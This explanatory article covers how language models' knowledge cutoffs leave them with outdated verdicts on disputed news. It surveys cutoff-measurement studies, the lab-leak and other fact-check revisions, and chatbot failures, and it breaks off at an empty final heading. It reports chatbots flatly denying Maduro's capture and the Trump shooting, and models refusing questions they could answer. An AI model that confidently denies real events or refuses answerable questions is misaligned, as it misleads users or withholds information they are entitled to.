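# How AI models should handle disputed news claims whose status changed after training

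## What a knowledge cutoff does to a disputed news story

A large language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it, and in doing so picks up much of what that text reports about the world. At some date, called the knowledge cutoff, its developer stops adding text, and part of what the model learned goes out of date as events continue. Simple facts go out of date when, for example, a minister leaves office or a company changes its name. Disputed claims are more awkward. A disputed claim is a factual allegation that credible sources disagreed on, or that none had confirmed, at a given date. Its status can change later if a court confirms it, a fact-checker debunks it, new evidence reopens it, or the person who made it withdraws it.

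In an invented example, a newspaper reports in March that the mayor of a mid-sized city took money from a building contractor. The mayor denies it, and no other outlet can confirm the story. The developer of a language model stops collecting training text in April. In September the mayor pleads guilty. In December a user asks the model whether the mayor took the money, and the model replies that the allegation is unproven and that the mayor denies it. This answer would have been good in April but is now false, and its wording gives the user no reason to suspect that.

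### How a model comes to hold a verdict

A model's verdict on a news story, its judgement that a claim is true, false or unproven, comes from its training text and is not written in by the developer. During training, the developer runs articles through the program and adjusts its internal numbers so that it predicts each next word a little better. If a mayor is accused over payments and later pleads guilty, articles that call the payments "alleged" push those numbers one way, and articles about the plea push them another. Most coverage of a running story appears before the story ends, so the doubtful articles usually outnumber the final ones. A report from March stays on the web unchanged after the plea, and nothing built into training gives it less weight than a report from September. When a user asks about the case, the model gives roughly the answer that most of the text supports. Fact-checkers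 and news outlets issue verdicts too, but they can usually point to the evidence and the day they weighed it.

In an early study, *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured this pull of older text. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and checked which month's version each model predicted best. The training data of one open model, RedPajamas, included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best predicted the versions from mid-2019. The researchers found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training data were versions from before 2023. Fresh crawls of the web keep picking up old copies of pages, and the filters that should remove duplicates miss copies that differ slightly.

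Those models are old now, but current ones behave similarly. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models about old addresses in Vietnam, which cut its 63 provinces to 34 on July 1, 2025, a change nobody disputes. At least 20 models had learned of the reform, meaning they gave the new province for half or more of the addresses when the question mentioned the reorganization. Without that reminder, 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Adding "as of" and a recent month before the question brought six of them to 100%. So these models had learned the newer fact but gave the older one by default. Phan and Nguyen did not inspect any training data, and they suggest the large amount of older text only as a possible cause. They also note that naming an abolished district in the question partly prompts the old answer.

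The cause is easier to see in code. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tested models on successive versions of programming libraries. Scores on the parts that kept changing fell by 4.8 points across releases before each model's cutoff and by a further 8.3 points after it, while scores on the stable parts did not fall. *LibEvoBench* attributes this to how much code using each version had accumulated by training time. News seems likely to work the same way, though none of these studies tested it. If it does, a guilty plea two weeks before the developer stopped collecting text might have changed little, because the model would have seen only a handful of articles on the plea and months of articles that said "alleged".

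### Announced and effective cutoffs

The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model has little or no training data. Developers usually announce one date, but Anthropic's *Models overview*, a documentation page for programmers, gives two. The training data cutoff is the end of the period that the training data cover, and the reliable knowledge cutoff is the date up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training data cutoff was July 2025 and the reliable knowledge cutoff was January 2025, so the model had some text about the news of the half-year between them, but not much. For a disputed story from that period, the training data could easily cover the accusation well and the outcome barely at all.

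Ordinary users may see only one of the two dates. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives February 2025 for the same model because it lists the reliable date. Both dates are June 2026 for Fable 5.1, which was released in September 2026.

Cheng and colleagues introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a source that a model matches best. Their method needs access to a model's word probabilities, which most commercial developers do not give. Later studies mostly ask dated questions and look for the month in which the right answers dry up:

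- Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have answered in advance.
- Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, used 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as monthly inflation figures and share prices.
- Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, asked 200 multiple-choice questions on finance and economic policy for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Their measured date is the month in which accuracy has finished falling.
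- *HindsightBench* (2026) estimated cutoffs from how well models recalled dated outcomes.

| Model | Announced cutoff | Measured cutoff | Source of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | October 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | mid-2021 | Qian and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 (reliable), July 2025 (training data) | February 2025 | Li and colleagues |
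| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 (reliable) | October 2025 | *HindsightBench* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 (both) | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |

A model's knowledge can stop short of the announced date for the reasons above, but it can also extend past it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that an announced date may cover only the main body of training text, while the ratings developers later collect from users add a little newer information.

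The two rows for Llama 3.3 differ by more than two years, most likely because a big news event generates far more text than one month's oil price. A model's effective cutoff therefore depends on the kind of fact, and it is probably earlier for a little-covered local scandal than for a war.

The apparent perfect agreement in the last row is a bit misleading. Anthropic names June 2026 as the month through which Haiku 5.5's knowledge is reliable, but in the test by Li and colleagues, the model's accuracy on this kind of fact began to fall in October 2025 and had reached its lowest level by June 2026. The method is not exact to the month. For economic policy and public affairs, its estimate of the low point was August 2026, after Anthropic's training data end. Some models show more than one drop. Pęzik and colleagues found two in Claude Sonnet 4, in February 2023 and December 2024, and suspect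 that Anthropic trained it on a thinner selection of text for the months in between.

### Memory, retrieval and calibration

Everything so far has concerned a language model's memory, which is what it can state from training alone, with no documents supplied in the conversation. Retrieval means fetching documents, usually by a web search, and giving them to the model before it answers. A search in December would probably have turned up the mayor's guilty plea.

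Retrieval only helps if something triggers it, and many questions give no sign that their answers depend on the date. Pęzik and colleagues describe asking Llama 3.1 whether factory workers with a certain level of lead in their blood needed medical attention. The model answered from older and laxer American standards and gave no indication that its answer might be out of date. The European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, a few months after the knowledge cutoff that the benchmark assigns to the model.

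A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its claims turn out to be true. If it gives 80% confidence to each of a hundred claims, about eighty of them are true. When the status of disputed claims changes after training, the model's calibration gets worse even though its parameters stay the same, so a model with excellent calibration in April has somewhat worse calibration in December.

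Qian and colleagues tested whether models can identify the periods they know well. They asked for each economic fact twice, once for the answer alone and once for the answer together with a choice between "I know this value" and "I do not know this value". GPT-5 got 76% of the facts right on a selection designed to defeat simple guessing, where chance is about 27%. It chose "I know this value" for 38% of the full set, and it answered 61% of the facts it marked as unknown correctly. Llama 3.3 erred in the other direction, because its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021 but it kept marking facts as known up to early 2023. A choice between two phrases is a crude measure of confidence, but errors this large, in opposite directions, make it hard to rely on a model's own account of where its knowledge ends.

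### Three situations that look alike

For news claims, "things after the cutoff" covers at least three problems, which differ in what the model's memory contains when someone asks about the claim. Users, and sometimes researchers, speak of them as one problem.

**Unseen event.** The event happened after the cutoff, so the training text doesn't mention it. That text describes only the earlier state of the world, which can make a report of the event look false, as when several chatbots denied the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In principle this is the easiest case to notice, because the model has no information about the event.

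In a **late resolution**, sources disputed the claim before the cutoff and someone settled it afterwards, as with the mayor. The model remembers plenty of material about the dispute, all of it once accurate. Investigations and trials tend to end, so if that material mentions one still open or pending, the model could take the passing of time as a reason to check.

A **reopened claim** is one that most sources treated as settled before the cutoff but that new evidence or a new inquiry reopened afterwards, as happened with the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. The model has learned a firm verdict that many respectable sources repeat, and nothing it learned suggests the verdict is in doubt, so this is probably the hardest of the three cases to catch without a search.

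The same story can fall under different headings for different models. Suppose a court settled a dispute in May 2025. Haiku 5.5 should reflect the ruling and a year of later coverage. Haiku 4.5's training data runs to July 2025, so it may well include the ruling, but the model's dense knowledge stops in February. For practical purposes, the ruling is a late resolution for Haiku 4.5, even though it came before one of the model's two official cutoffs.

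### Two opposite errors

A stale verdict is one that fitted the evidence when the model was trained but no longer does. In December, "The allegation is unproven" is a stale verdict, although it sounds careful. A hedge is wording that expresses doubt about a claim instead of giving a firm verdict, for instance by warning that things may have changed. It is a needless hedge if the evidence has settled the claim, as when a user asks whether a long-convicted fraudster committed fraud and gets a paragraph about allegations and evolving situations.

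Hedging more across the board reduces stale verdicts but adds needless hedges. Suppose, for example, that a model remembers firm verdicts on 100 settled claims, all correct at the time of training, and ten of the claims have since changed status. If it states all 100 verdicts flatly, users get ten stale verdicts. If it hedges on all 100, they get no stale verdicts but 90 needless hedges. If it hedges on a random half, they get about five stale verdicts and 45 needless hedges. To reduce both errors at once, the model needs some way to tell which claims have changed, either a clue in memory or a successful search.

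Tests without search show that real models sit far apart on that line, although these tests use undisputed facts and count refusals to answer, which are blunter than hedges. Li and colleagues asked several models the same questions about January to September 2026 in two ways. When GPT-6 Astra had to pick one of four options, it got 53.8% right, which suggests it could answer about 38% of the questions without guessing. When it could also say "I don't know", it did so 96.4% of the time, so it was almost never wrong but withheld most of the answers it could have given. GPT-5.6 Terra declined 63.7% of the time and got only about half of its remaining answers right, so it answered roughly one question in six incorrectly.

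*LLMLagBench* shows a similar contrast in its news questions. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 46.8% of the questions about February 2023 to December 2024, a period before its announced cutoff, and averaged 0.93 out of 2. If refusals scored zero, the answers it did give averaged about 1.75. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32.2% of the questions about events after its measured cutoff, and on the same assumption its answers averaged about 0.28. Some of Sonnet 4's refusals must have reflected real gaps in its knowledge, since the benchmark instructed every model to say "I don't know" when it did not know. Still, Sonnet 4 probably withheld a fair amount of accurate information, while GPT-OSS-120B gave a lot of inaccurate information.

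Developers watch for both errors but do not always manage to reduce them together. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) reports a test that marks each factual answer as right, wrong or declined. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than Sonnet 5 but also slightly more wrong ones, so it declined less often. In a separate review of simulated conversations, Anthropic counts dodging a sensitive political or social question, or answering it too cautiously, as one of eight kinds of misleading behavior. Sonnet 5.5 did about as badly as Sonnet 5 on this kind, though it improved on the other seven.

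## How disputed news claims get confirmed, debunked or reopened

The claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory is a well-known example of a reopened claim. Some people still wrongly call it debunked, and others wrongly think investigators have confirmed it. Part of the confusion is that "lab leak" covers two claims. One is that scientists built or altered the virus. The other is that a virus escaped from a laboratory by accident, and that virus could have been collected in the wild and never altered. Evidence that the virus wasn't engineered is therefore only weak evidence against an accident.

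### The laboratory-leak case

On September 15, 2020, virologist Li-Meng Yan told Fox News host Tucker Carlson that the COVID-19 virus was "a man-made virus created in the lab". Funke (2020), in *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory*, rated her statement "Pants on Fire", the lowest rating on the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. The main evidence was *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2*, a March 2020 paper in which several biologists examined the virus's genome and concluded that nobody had manipulated it. Funke wrote that the genome "rules out" laboratory manipulation.

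That was a verdict on the engineering claim. Funke also noted in the article that a natural virus might still have escaped while researchers were studying it, a possibility the US Defense Intelligence Agency had considered. But a reader could easily miss that sentence. According to the summary at the top, health authorities had repeatedly said that the virus "was not derived from a lab", which would also rule out an accident. Carlson had also blurred the two claims on air by asking Yan why she believed the virus "came from a lab in Wuhan".

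On May 17, 2021, PolitiFact removed the item from its database and put an editor's note above the archived text. In the note, PolitiFact explained that it had relied on researchers who asserted that nobody could have manipulated the virus, and that this assertion was "now more widely disputed". It now considered the claim "unsupported by evidence and in dispute", which is still fairly unfavorable to Yan. PolitiFact withdrew its verdict but did not issue the opposite one. It is a mistake to cite the note as an admission that the virus leaked from a laboratory, because the item was about whether the virus was engineered, and PolitiFact did not endorse that claim either.

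*USA Today* had changed its verdict on the broader claim a year earlier, as the press-ethics site iMediaEthics recounts in *USA Today changes 'did coronavirus begin in a laboratory?' fact check*. On March 21, 2020, the newspaper rated the claim that the virus began in a Chinese laboratory "FALSE", adding that there was "no evidence to suggest otherwise". On April 21 it changed the rating to "PARTLY FALSE". It still called the engineering claim untrue, but wrote that "no conclusions can be drawn" about where the virus began and that circumstantial evidence suggested it could have escaped through a lapse in safety. It also changed the claim it was rating, from whether the virus began in a laboratory to whether it *may* have. "Partly false" is an odd rating for the reworded claim, because the newspaper conceded in the same article that the virus may have begun in a laboratory.

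In February 2020, *The Washington Post* accused Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, of repeating a "debunked" conspiracy theory. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2021) reported that the *Post* removed both "debunked" and "conspiracy theory" fifteen months later because "then as now, there was no determination about the origins of the virus". Cotton's position had been milder than the coverage suggested. In tweets in February 2020, he called a natural origin the most likely explanation and an accidental release the second most likely.

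By May 2021, fewer experts and journalists were willing to call the question settled, but the evidence had changed much less. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist quoted in the original *Post* story, told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that the reassessments followed no new scientific discovery and that all the evidence had been available a year before. Ebright is not neutral, since he has long favored the laboratory explanation. But PolitiFact also cited no new finding in its note, and the *Post* conceded much the same with the phrase "then as now". A stale verdict is supposed to have fitted the evidence when it was reached, and "false" was probably too strong for the accident claim even in March 2020.

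### Where the question stands in 2026

The first international investigation into the origin of COVID-19, a joint report by the World Health Organization (WHO) and China in March 2021, called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely". According to Terra Daily, critics objected that the team had lacked access and had not seriously evaluated a leak, and WHO set up a new group of 27 experts that July. WHO (2025) announced on June 27, 2025, that the group had concluded that the evidence so far favors an animal origin, in which people caught the virus from bats or from another species that bats had infected. The group left the question open because China had not handed over hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets or information on work and safety at the city's laboratories. WHO's director-general said that all hypotheses, including a leak, "must remain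 on the table".

The group was firmer about engineering and found no scientific evidence of deliberate manipulation followed by a safety breach, according to Holmes, Rambaut and colleagues (2025) in *COVID conspiracy theories are making it harder to prevent the next pandemic*. These four virologists also co-wrote the March 2020 genome paper that PolitiFact relied on, so they are parties to the dispute.

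Most virologists who study the origin of Covid-19 favor an animal source. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026), an NPR report from July, describes two 2022 papers in *Science* on the earliest known cases, which clustered around a market in Wuhan. It also describes a 2024 paper in *Cell* showing that susceptible animals and the virus had been in the same part of that market. Nobody has found an infected animal there. In *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable*, Weissman (2026) also disputes the statistics and argues that several lines of evidence point to an earlier start somewhere else.

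American intelligence agencies are more divided. In January 2025 the CIA judged a research-related origin more likely than a natural one, but with "low confidence", a term agencies use when their information is thin or fragmentary. CBS News reported that the judgement rested on no new intelligence, and the CIA still regarded both origins as plausible. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) goes much further, presenting a leak as the "true origins" of COVID-19.

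In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published nearly 400 pages of records under the heading *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* describes one of the records, a May 2020 assessment by an American national laboratory. The assessment concluded that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had all the conditions necessary for an accidental release of a laboratory-modified virus. That finding does not show that a release happened. According to the South Asian Herald, the intelligence agencies issued no new joint conclusion after the records were published.

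The accident claim is unresolved. Most specialists think an accident is less likely than an animal origin, but some government bodies disagree. The engineering claim has less support.

### Three shorter cases

The laboratory-leak dispute was never resolved. Three political stories from the same period came closer to resolution, but they moved in different directions and hurt different parties.

**The Downing Street parties.** On November 30, 2021, the *Daily Mirror* reported that staff at the British prime minister's office had held parties in late 2020, when lockdown rules banned them. Prime Minister Boris Johnson told the House of Commons the next day that "all guidance was followed completely". On December 8 he told the House he had been repeatedly assured that there had been no party. The Metropolitan Police fined Johnson on April 12, 2022, and closed its investigation on May 19 after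 issuing 126 fines for events on eight dates. In June 2023 a Commons committee found that Johnson had deliberately misled the House.

That confirms the core of the story about as firmly as news ever gets confirmed, but not every detail. The police fined Johnson for only one event, a birthday gathering in June 2020. Sue Gray, the civil servant who wrote the government's report, stopped looking into an alleged party in the prime minister's flat when the police investigation began, and reached no finding on it.

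**The Hunter Biden laptop.** On October 14, 2020, three weeks before the US presidential election, the *New York Post* published emails from a laptop that it said Hunter Biden, son of the Democratic candidate Joe Biden, had left at a repair shop. Twitter blocked links to the story. On October 19, more than 50 former intelligence officials wrote in an open letter that the affair had "all the classic earmarks of a Russian information operation". They added that they had no evidence of Russian involvement, but people who cited the letter often left that out.

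In March 2022, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* each reported that some of the Hunter Biden laptop emails were authentic. The *Post*'s experts verified about 22,000 of the nearly 129,000 emails on a copy of the laptop's drive but could not determine whether most of the rest were authentic. Federal prosecutors used the laptop as evidence when they tried Hunter Biden on gun charges in June 2024. None of this established the larger accusation that Joe Biden had corruptly used public office to help the family business. House Republicans made that accusation in an impeachment report in August 2024, but the House never voted on it. Saying without qualification that "the laptop story was true" therefore overstates the evidence, though calling it "Russian disinformation" is much less accurate.

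**The alleged Russian bounties.** On June 26, 2020, *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a Russian military unit offered Taliban-linked militants bounties for killing coalition troops in Afghanistan. President Donald Trump called the story a hoax, while many politicians and commentators treated the bounties as established fact. On April 15, 2021, a senior Biden administration official told reporters that the agencies had only "low to moderate confidence" in the assessment, partly because it relied on what detainees had said.

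The report that a Russian unit had paid bounties for killing Americans in Afghanistan had weakened, but nobody had debunked it. Officials expressed more confidence that the unit had ties to the Afghan network than that it had paid for killings, and they never publicly established that a bounty led to a particular American death. In January 2025 the investigative outlet *The Insider* named Russian officers who, it reported, had run such payments, so the claim's status may change again.

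### "Unproven" and "false"

In these stories, people repeatedly treated "there is no evidence yet" as "this is false". *USA Today* did so within a single paragraph in March 2020. Many people did it with the Hunter Biden laptop, when the emails were only unverified, and Trump did it with the alleged Russian bounties.

To call a claim false, a fact-checker needs evidence against it, such as a document showing that the accused was elsewhere. If there is little evidence either way, the right verdict is "unproven". A lack of evidence counts against a claim only to the extent that evidence would have turned up by now if the claim were true.

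Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and supporting evidence could appear only if it were true. If a true claim has a 95% chance of producing public evidence within a month, a month without any lowers the probability from 50% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 1), or about 5%. If that chance is only 10%, the probability falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or about 47%. A reported explosion in a city center is like the first case. A laboratory accident in a country that withholds its records is much closer to the second, so the lack of evidence in March 2020 should have changed people's estimates very little. Likewise, the failure to find an infected animal in Wuhan counts against the market explanation only to the extent that investigators had a good chance of finding one.

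The opposite mistake is to present a weak judgement as confirmation. When the CIA announced its low-confidence view, the *Daily Mail* reported in a headline that the agency "now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab". The fact-checking site Science Feedback rated the headline a misrepresentation because the CIA had said that both explanations remained possible.

Researchers who collect fact-checks can also make the mistake of labeling unproven claims false, and on a larger scale. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) describes a dataset for which researchers sorted the 500 most common verdicts into true and false, putting "unproven" and "mixture" under false. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023), which covers 35,014 statements from PolitiFact and the fact-checking site Snopes, likewise counts "half true" and "mixture" as false. Two groups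 are a poor record of disputed news because they don't show when a fact-checker was waiting for more evidence, though they may be good enough for counting which politicians get checked.

Fact-checkers publish many of their verdicts in ClaimReview, a machine-readable format that search engines and social platforms can use. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) analyzed 214,646 ClaimReview entries from January 2019 to April 2024 and grouped their ratings into false (76.3%), unclear (19.4%) and true (4.3%). Fact-checkers mostly choose claims they already suspect, so these figures don't show what share of disputed news is false. But because "true" ratings are so rare, a claim confirmed after a long dispute will probably have few of them.

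### How long rumors take to resolve

The cases above took between one and about seventeen months to change status, but they are famous partly because they took so long. A study of breaking news on Twitter is the best starting point for a more typical figure.

Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016), in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, followed nine events from 2014 and 2015, among them the Charlie Hebdo shooting, the Germanwings crash and a false report that a footballer had Ebola. Journalists on the team tracked the events as they happened and picked out widely shared tweets that made unverified claims. After a consensus had emerged on the facts, they marked each story as true, false or still unverified and looked for the tweet that had settled it. The researchers then studied a random sample of 330 conversation threads, each started by one such tweet:

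| Final status | Threads | Median time to resolution |
|---|---|---|
| True | 159 | about 2 hours |
| False | 68 | over 14 hours |
| Still unverified | 103 | none |

Most true rumors were settled within five hours, but many false ones were still unresolved after ten. One likely reason is that a single official statement can confirm an event, while debunking a rumor requires showing that the event didn't happen.

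These medians make resolution look quicker than it was. The journalists could find a settling tweet for only 129 of the 227 threads that turned out true or false. Zubiaga and colleagues note that some of the other 98 may have been settled later, or away from Twitter. Another 103 threads were unverified, so the study has a resolution time for only 39% of its 330 threads. The threads also overlap, because they belong to 140 stories, only 41 of which have a known settling tweet. A hostage-taking is also a different kind of dispute from an accusation of bribery, which may have to wait for a court.

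Language models rarely give outdated verdicts on rumors that are resolved within two hours, because the training text includes the outcome unless the event happened right at the knowledge cutoff. Outdated verdicts come from the claims that are slowest to resolve, which this study measured least well.

The study also supports the previous section's assumption that most text about a running story appears before the story ends. In seven of the eight events with enough data, more than half of the retweets passed on claims that were unverified at the time, and for the Charlie Hebdo shooting the share was 96%. These figures are inflated because some of the claims were never resolved. Retweeting was heaviest in the first minutes and faded within about 20, usually well before anyone had resolved the claim. Users mostly supported rumors while they were unresolved, and news organizations sometimes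 spread false ones in confident, well-sourced language.

### How often fact-checkers change a rating

There seems to be no published figure for the share of fact-checkers' ratings that later change. Such a figure would help estimate how many of the verdicts a model learned in training are now out of date. The closest available figures measure other things.

*Beyond compliance* (2026) examined how European fact-checking organizations correct their own errors. More than half of the organizations had published fewer than ten corrections, if any. That could mean that they make few mistakes or that they seldom admit them, and a correction rate can't be calculated without knowing how many fact-checks each one published. Some corrections also leave the fact-check's rating unchanged, as when an editor fixes a misspelled name.

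Agreement between fact-checkers is much better documented. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, compared 22,349 articles from Snopes and PolitiFact and, after some adjustment, found only one conflicting verdict among 749 matching claims. This is some evidence against carelessness or bias at either site. It is weaker evidence that the verdicts will hold up later, because two fact-checkers who consult the same experts in the same month will agree, and if those experts are overconfident and turn out to be wrong, both verdicts will be wrong too.

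The only figure that resembles a revision rate comes from Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write notes on misleading posts and other users rate them. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) tracked 44,664 notes whose first decided status was "helpful". Of these, 70.0% kept that status and the other 30.0% returned to "needs more ratings". The paper describes note statuses as highly stable, which is fair for the whole collection, because 83.3% of all notes never left "needs more ratings", but less so for notes first rated helpful.

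The 30% figure does not carry over to professional fact-checks. A note's status reflects how useful raters found the note, and it can lapse because more people voted, with no new evidence about the post. The lapsed notes also went back to undecided, and none moved to "not helpful", much as PolitiFact withdrew its rating without reversing it. The rate for professional fact-checks is probably far lower on average, since most of them concern doctored photos and invented quotations that nobody will ever vindicate. It could be considerably higher for live political and scientific disputes, but nobody has measured either rate.

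### What a withdrawn verdict leaves online

Fact-checkers rarely delete a verdict they no longer stand by. PolitiFact kept the whole laboratory fact-check "for transparency and archival purposes", which is good practice for human readers, who see the note first, but makes the page less helpful as training text. The note is about 90 words long, and more than a thousand words of the original follow it, still ending in "inaccurate and ridiculous" and "Pants on Fire". PolitiFact added "Archived fact-check" to the headline but kept the word "debunked". Its site also has a second copy of Funke's article at another URL, with the same note.

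Copies of a verdict made elsewhere may have no note about its withdrawal. In September 2020 PolitiFact also distributed the verdict through a WhatsApp chatbot, and Facebook had labeled the interview clip as false information. Researchers also copy verdicts in bulk. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025), a paper on automated fact-checking, draws on a collection of 21,152 PolitiFact verdicts that Misra released in 2022. Each entry has eight fields, including the statement, the rating and the date of the fact-check, but none for a later correction or withdrawal. A copy made before a rating is withdrawn keeps the old rating unless someone checks the site again and updates it.

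Newspapers more often edit the article in place, which leaves two versions in circulation. iMediaEthics could still read *USA Today*'s original "FALSE" verdict in the Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages. A developer that trains a model on archived pages could include the original March version, the edited April version or both. Cheng and colleagues found that web crawls keep picking up old copies of Wikipedia pages.

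Articles that repeated PolitiFact's verdict may also stay unchanged, since their publishers had no duty to follow its corrections and often didn't know there was one. Outlets can leave their own stories uncorrected too. The day after *The Washington Post* corrected its February 2020 story about Cotton, a *New York Times* article from the same week as that story, headlined "Senator Tom Cotton Repeats Fringe Theory of Coronavirus Origins", was still online in English and Chinese without a correction.

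## Recorded cases of chatbots denying true events and confirming false ones

PolitiFact's withdrawn laboratory verdict would be a good test of whether chatbots repeat a fact-check that its publisher no longer stands by. Most publicly recorded failures are simpler. Chatbots have denied events that happened after their knowledge cutoff, named former officeholders as current ones and accepted fake pictures as real. None of these well-known cases involved a withdrawn fact-check, but they are relevant to disputed news because a system that never runs a search, or misreads the results, will get a disputed claim wrong in the same way.

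### Meta AI and the attempted assassination of Donald Trump

On July 13, 2024, a gunman shot at Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, at a rally in Pennsylvania. Meta AI, the assistant built into Facebook and WhatsApp, gave many people who asked about the shooting a generic reply that it could not provide any information. It told a few that the shooting had not happened.

The refusals were deliberate. In *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*, Kaplan, Meta's vice president for global policy, wrote that a chatbot's answers depend on its training data, and that the web was full of confusion and conspiracy theories in the first days after the shooting. Meta preferred no answer to a wrong one, so it programmed the assistant not to discuss the event. Kaplan conceded that the company should have updated those replies sooner. He called the denials "hallucinations", the industry's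 word for statements that a model makes up.

That word explains little here. Kaplan's post contains two better explanations, though he doesn't choose between them. A model trained before July 2024 had no information about the shooting. An assistant that searched the web could have picked up the many posts claiming that no attempt had taken place. The first model needs to search, while the second needs to judge its sources better.

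Kaplan also described a mistake by Meta's image-matching system. A fact-checker had correctly flagged a doctored photo in which the Secret Service agents around Trump seemed to be smiling. Meta's software, which also labels near copies of flagged pictures, then applied the same label to the genuine photo. People made a similar mistake when they applied verdicts on an engineered virus to the separate claim of a laboratory accident.

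### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On January 3, 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), a *Columbia Journalism Review* article by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, quotes two of the replies. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, answered that the question's premise had no support in "credible reporting or official records".

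Perplexity and ChatGPT also suggested why the user might be confused. Perplexity cited "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". ChatGPT blamed "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation", according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom *Wired* interviewed for its story. Marcus adds in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake.

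The suspicion of misinformation had some basis, because fakes were spreading. PolitiFact found that one picture, which showed soldiers in fatigues escorting Maduro, came from an X user who said he had made it with AI. But the raid was real, and Marcus notes that accurate reporting already existed when *Wired* asked its questions.

*Wired* called the wrong answers "expected behavior" and attributed them to the knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. Marcus takes a similar view, describing language models on their own as "inevitably stuck in the past".

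The Tow Center disagreed after giving ChatGPT the same question on January 5. This time the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so both answers presumably came from a model with the same cutoff. The Tow Center concluded that the system had failed to search the first time. ChatGPT does not search for every question, because searching uses computing power and makes users wait. An automatic routing system decides when to search, and the companies do not disclose how their routing systems work.

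This is a convincing argument that the cutoff is not the whole explanation, but it is weaker evidence of how the routing normally behaves. The retest compares only two answers, with two days of heavy news coverage between them. Marcus also reports that ChatGPT no longer made the error when he tried it a couple of hours after the first reports, and he suspects that OpenAI had already patched the problem. If so, the January 5 answer may reflect the patch. But his only evidence of a patch is the changed answer, which inconsistent routing could also have produced. In either case, the model's answers improved while its memory stayed the same.

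Perplexity's explanation fits the Tow Center's view. A spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told *Wired* that the question had set off a "likely fraud" flag. According to CJR, this means that something in the wording or context led the system to use less computing on the question, so the answer could rest on old data. If that is right, the design is bad for news, because a surprising question may well be about an event missing from the model's training data, which is when a search matters most.

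The failure seems to have been short-lived. The Indian news site Republic World (2026) reported on January 5 that it had asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok the same questions about the capture, and that most of them answered accurately.

### Expected behavior or a product defect

*Wired* had advised readers to remember that AI platforms are "likely to be stuck in the past". The Tow Center's larger complaint was that this advice puts the responsibility on users, who cannot see how a system has routed their question and so cannot know when the advice applies. The Tow Center considers it a "product defect" if a company advertises live search as keeping its answers current, but the search does not run on a plain question about the day's biggest story.

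The two positions are more compatible than they sound. *Wired* was right that anyone who knew how these systems work would have expected some of them to make mistakes in the first hours, but a manufacturer can still be responsible for a fault it expected.

The case against Perplexity is stronger than the case against OpenAI, even though ChatGPT's denial was blunter, because Perplexity promised more. Perplexity says in marketing quoted by CJR that "content is sourced from the Web in real time", and its answer about Maduro plainly fell short of that. OpenAI says that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask", so ChatGPT can choose wrongly without breaking that promise.

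The Tow Center was also troubled by the tone of the replies, which could persuade users that someone had manipulated them. It called Perplexity's answer technically accurate because the answer said Maduro was president "as of late 2025". That was too generous, because the same reply also denied the invasion outright, with no date attached. The dated statement was accurate, and on its own it would have let readers know where Perplexity's information stopped.

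Two websites then misreported the test. msinformationtech's *AI Chatbots and Real-Time News* (2026), published the day after the raid, presents the capture as a "hypothetical, fabricated news event" and praises ChatGPT's denial as factually correct. The AI Report's *AI Chatbots Show Mixed Accuracy on Breaking News Events* likewise describes *Wired*'s test as using a "fabricated scenario". Neither page is a useful source on the test, but both are good examples of the error *Wired* was writing about. A chatbot that searches the web for the raid may now find them.

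### Outdated answers in the EBU and BBC study

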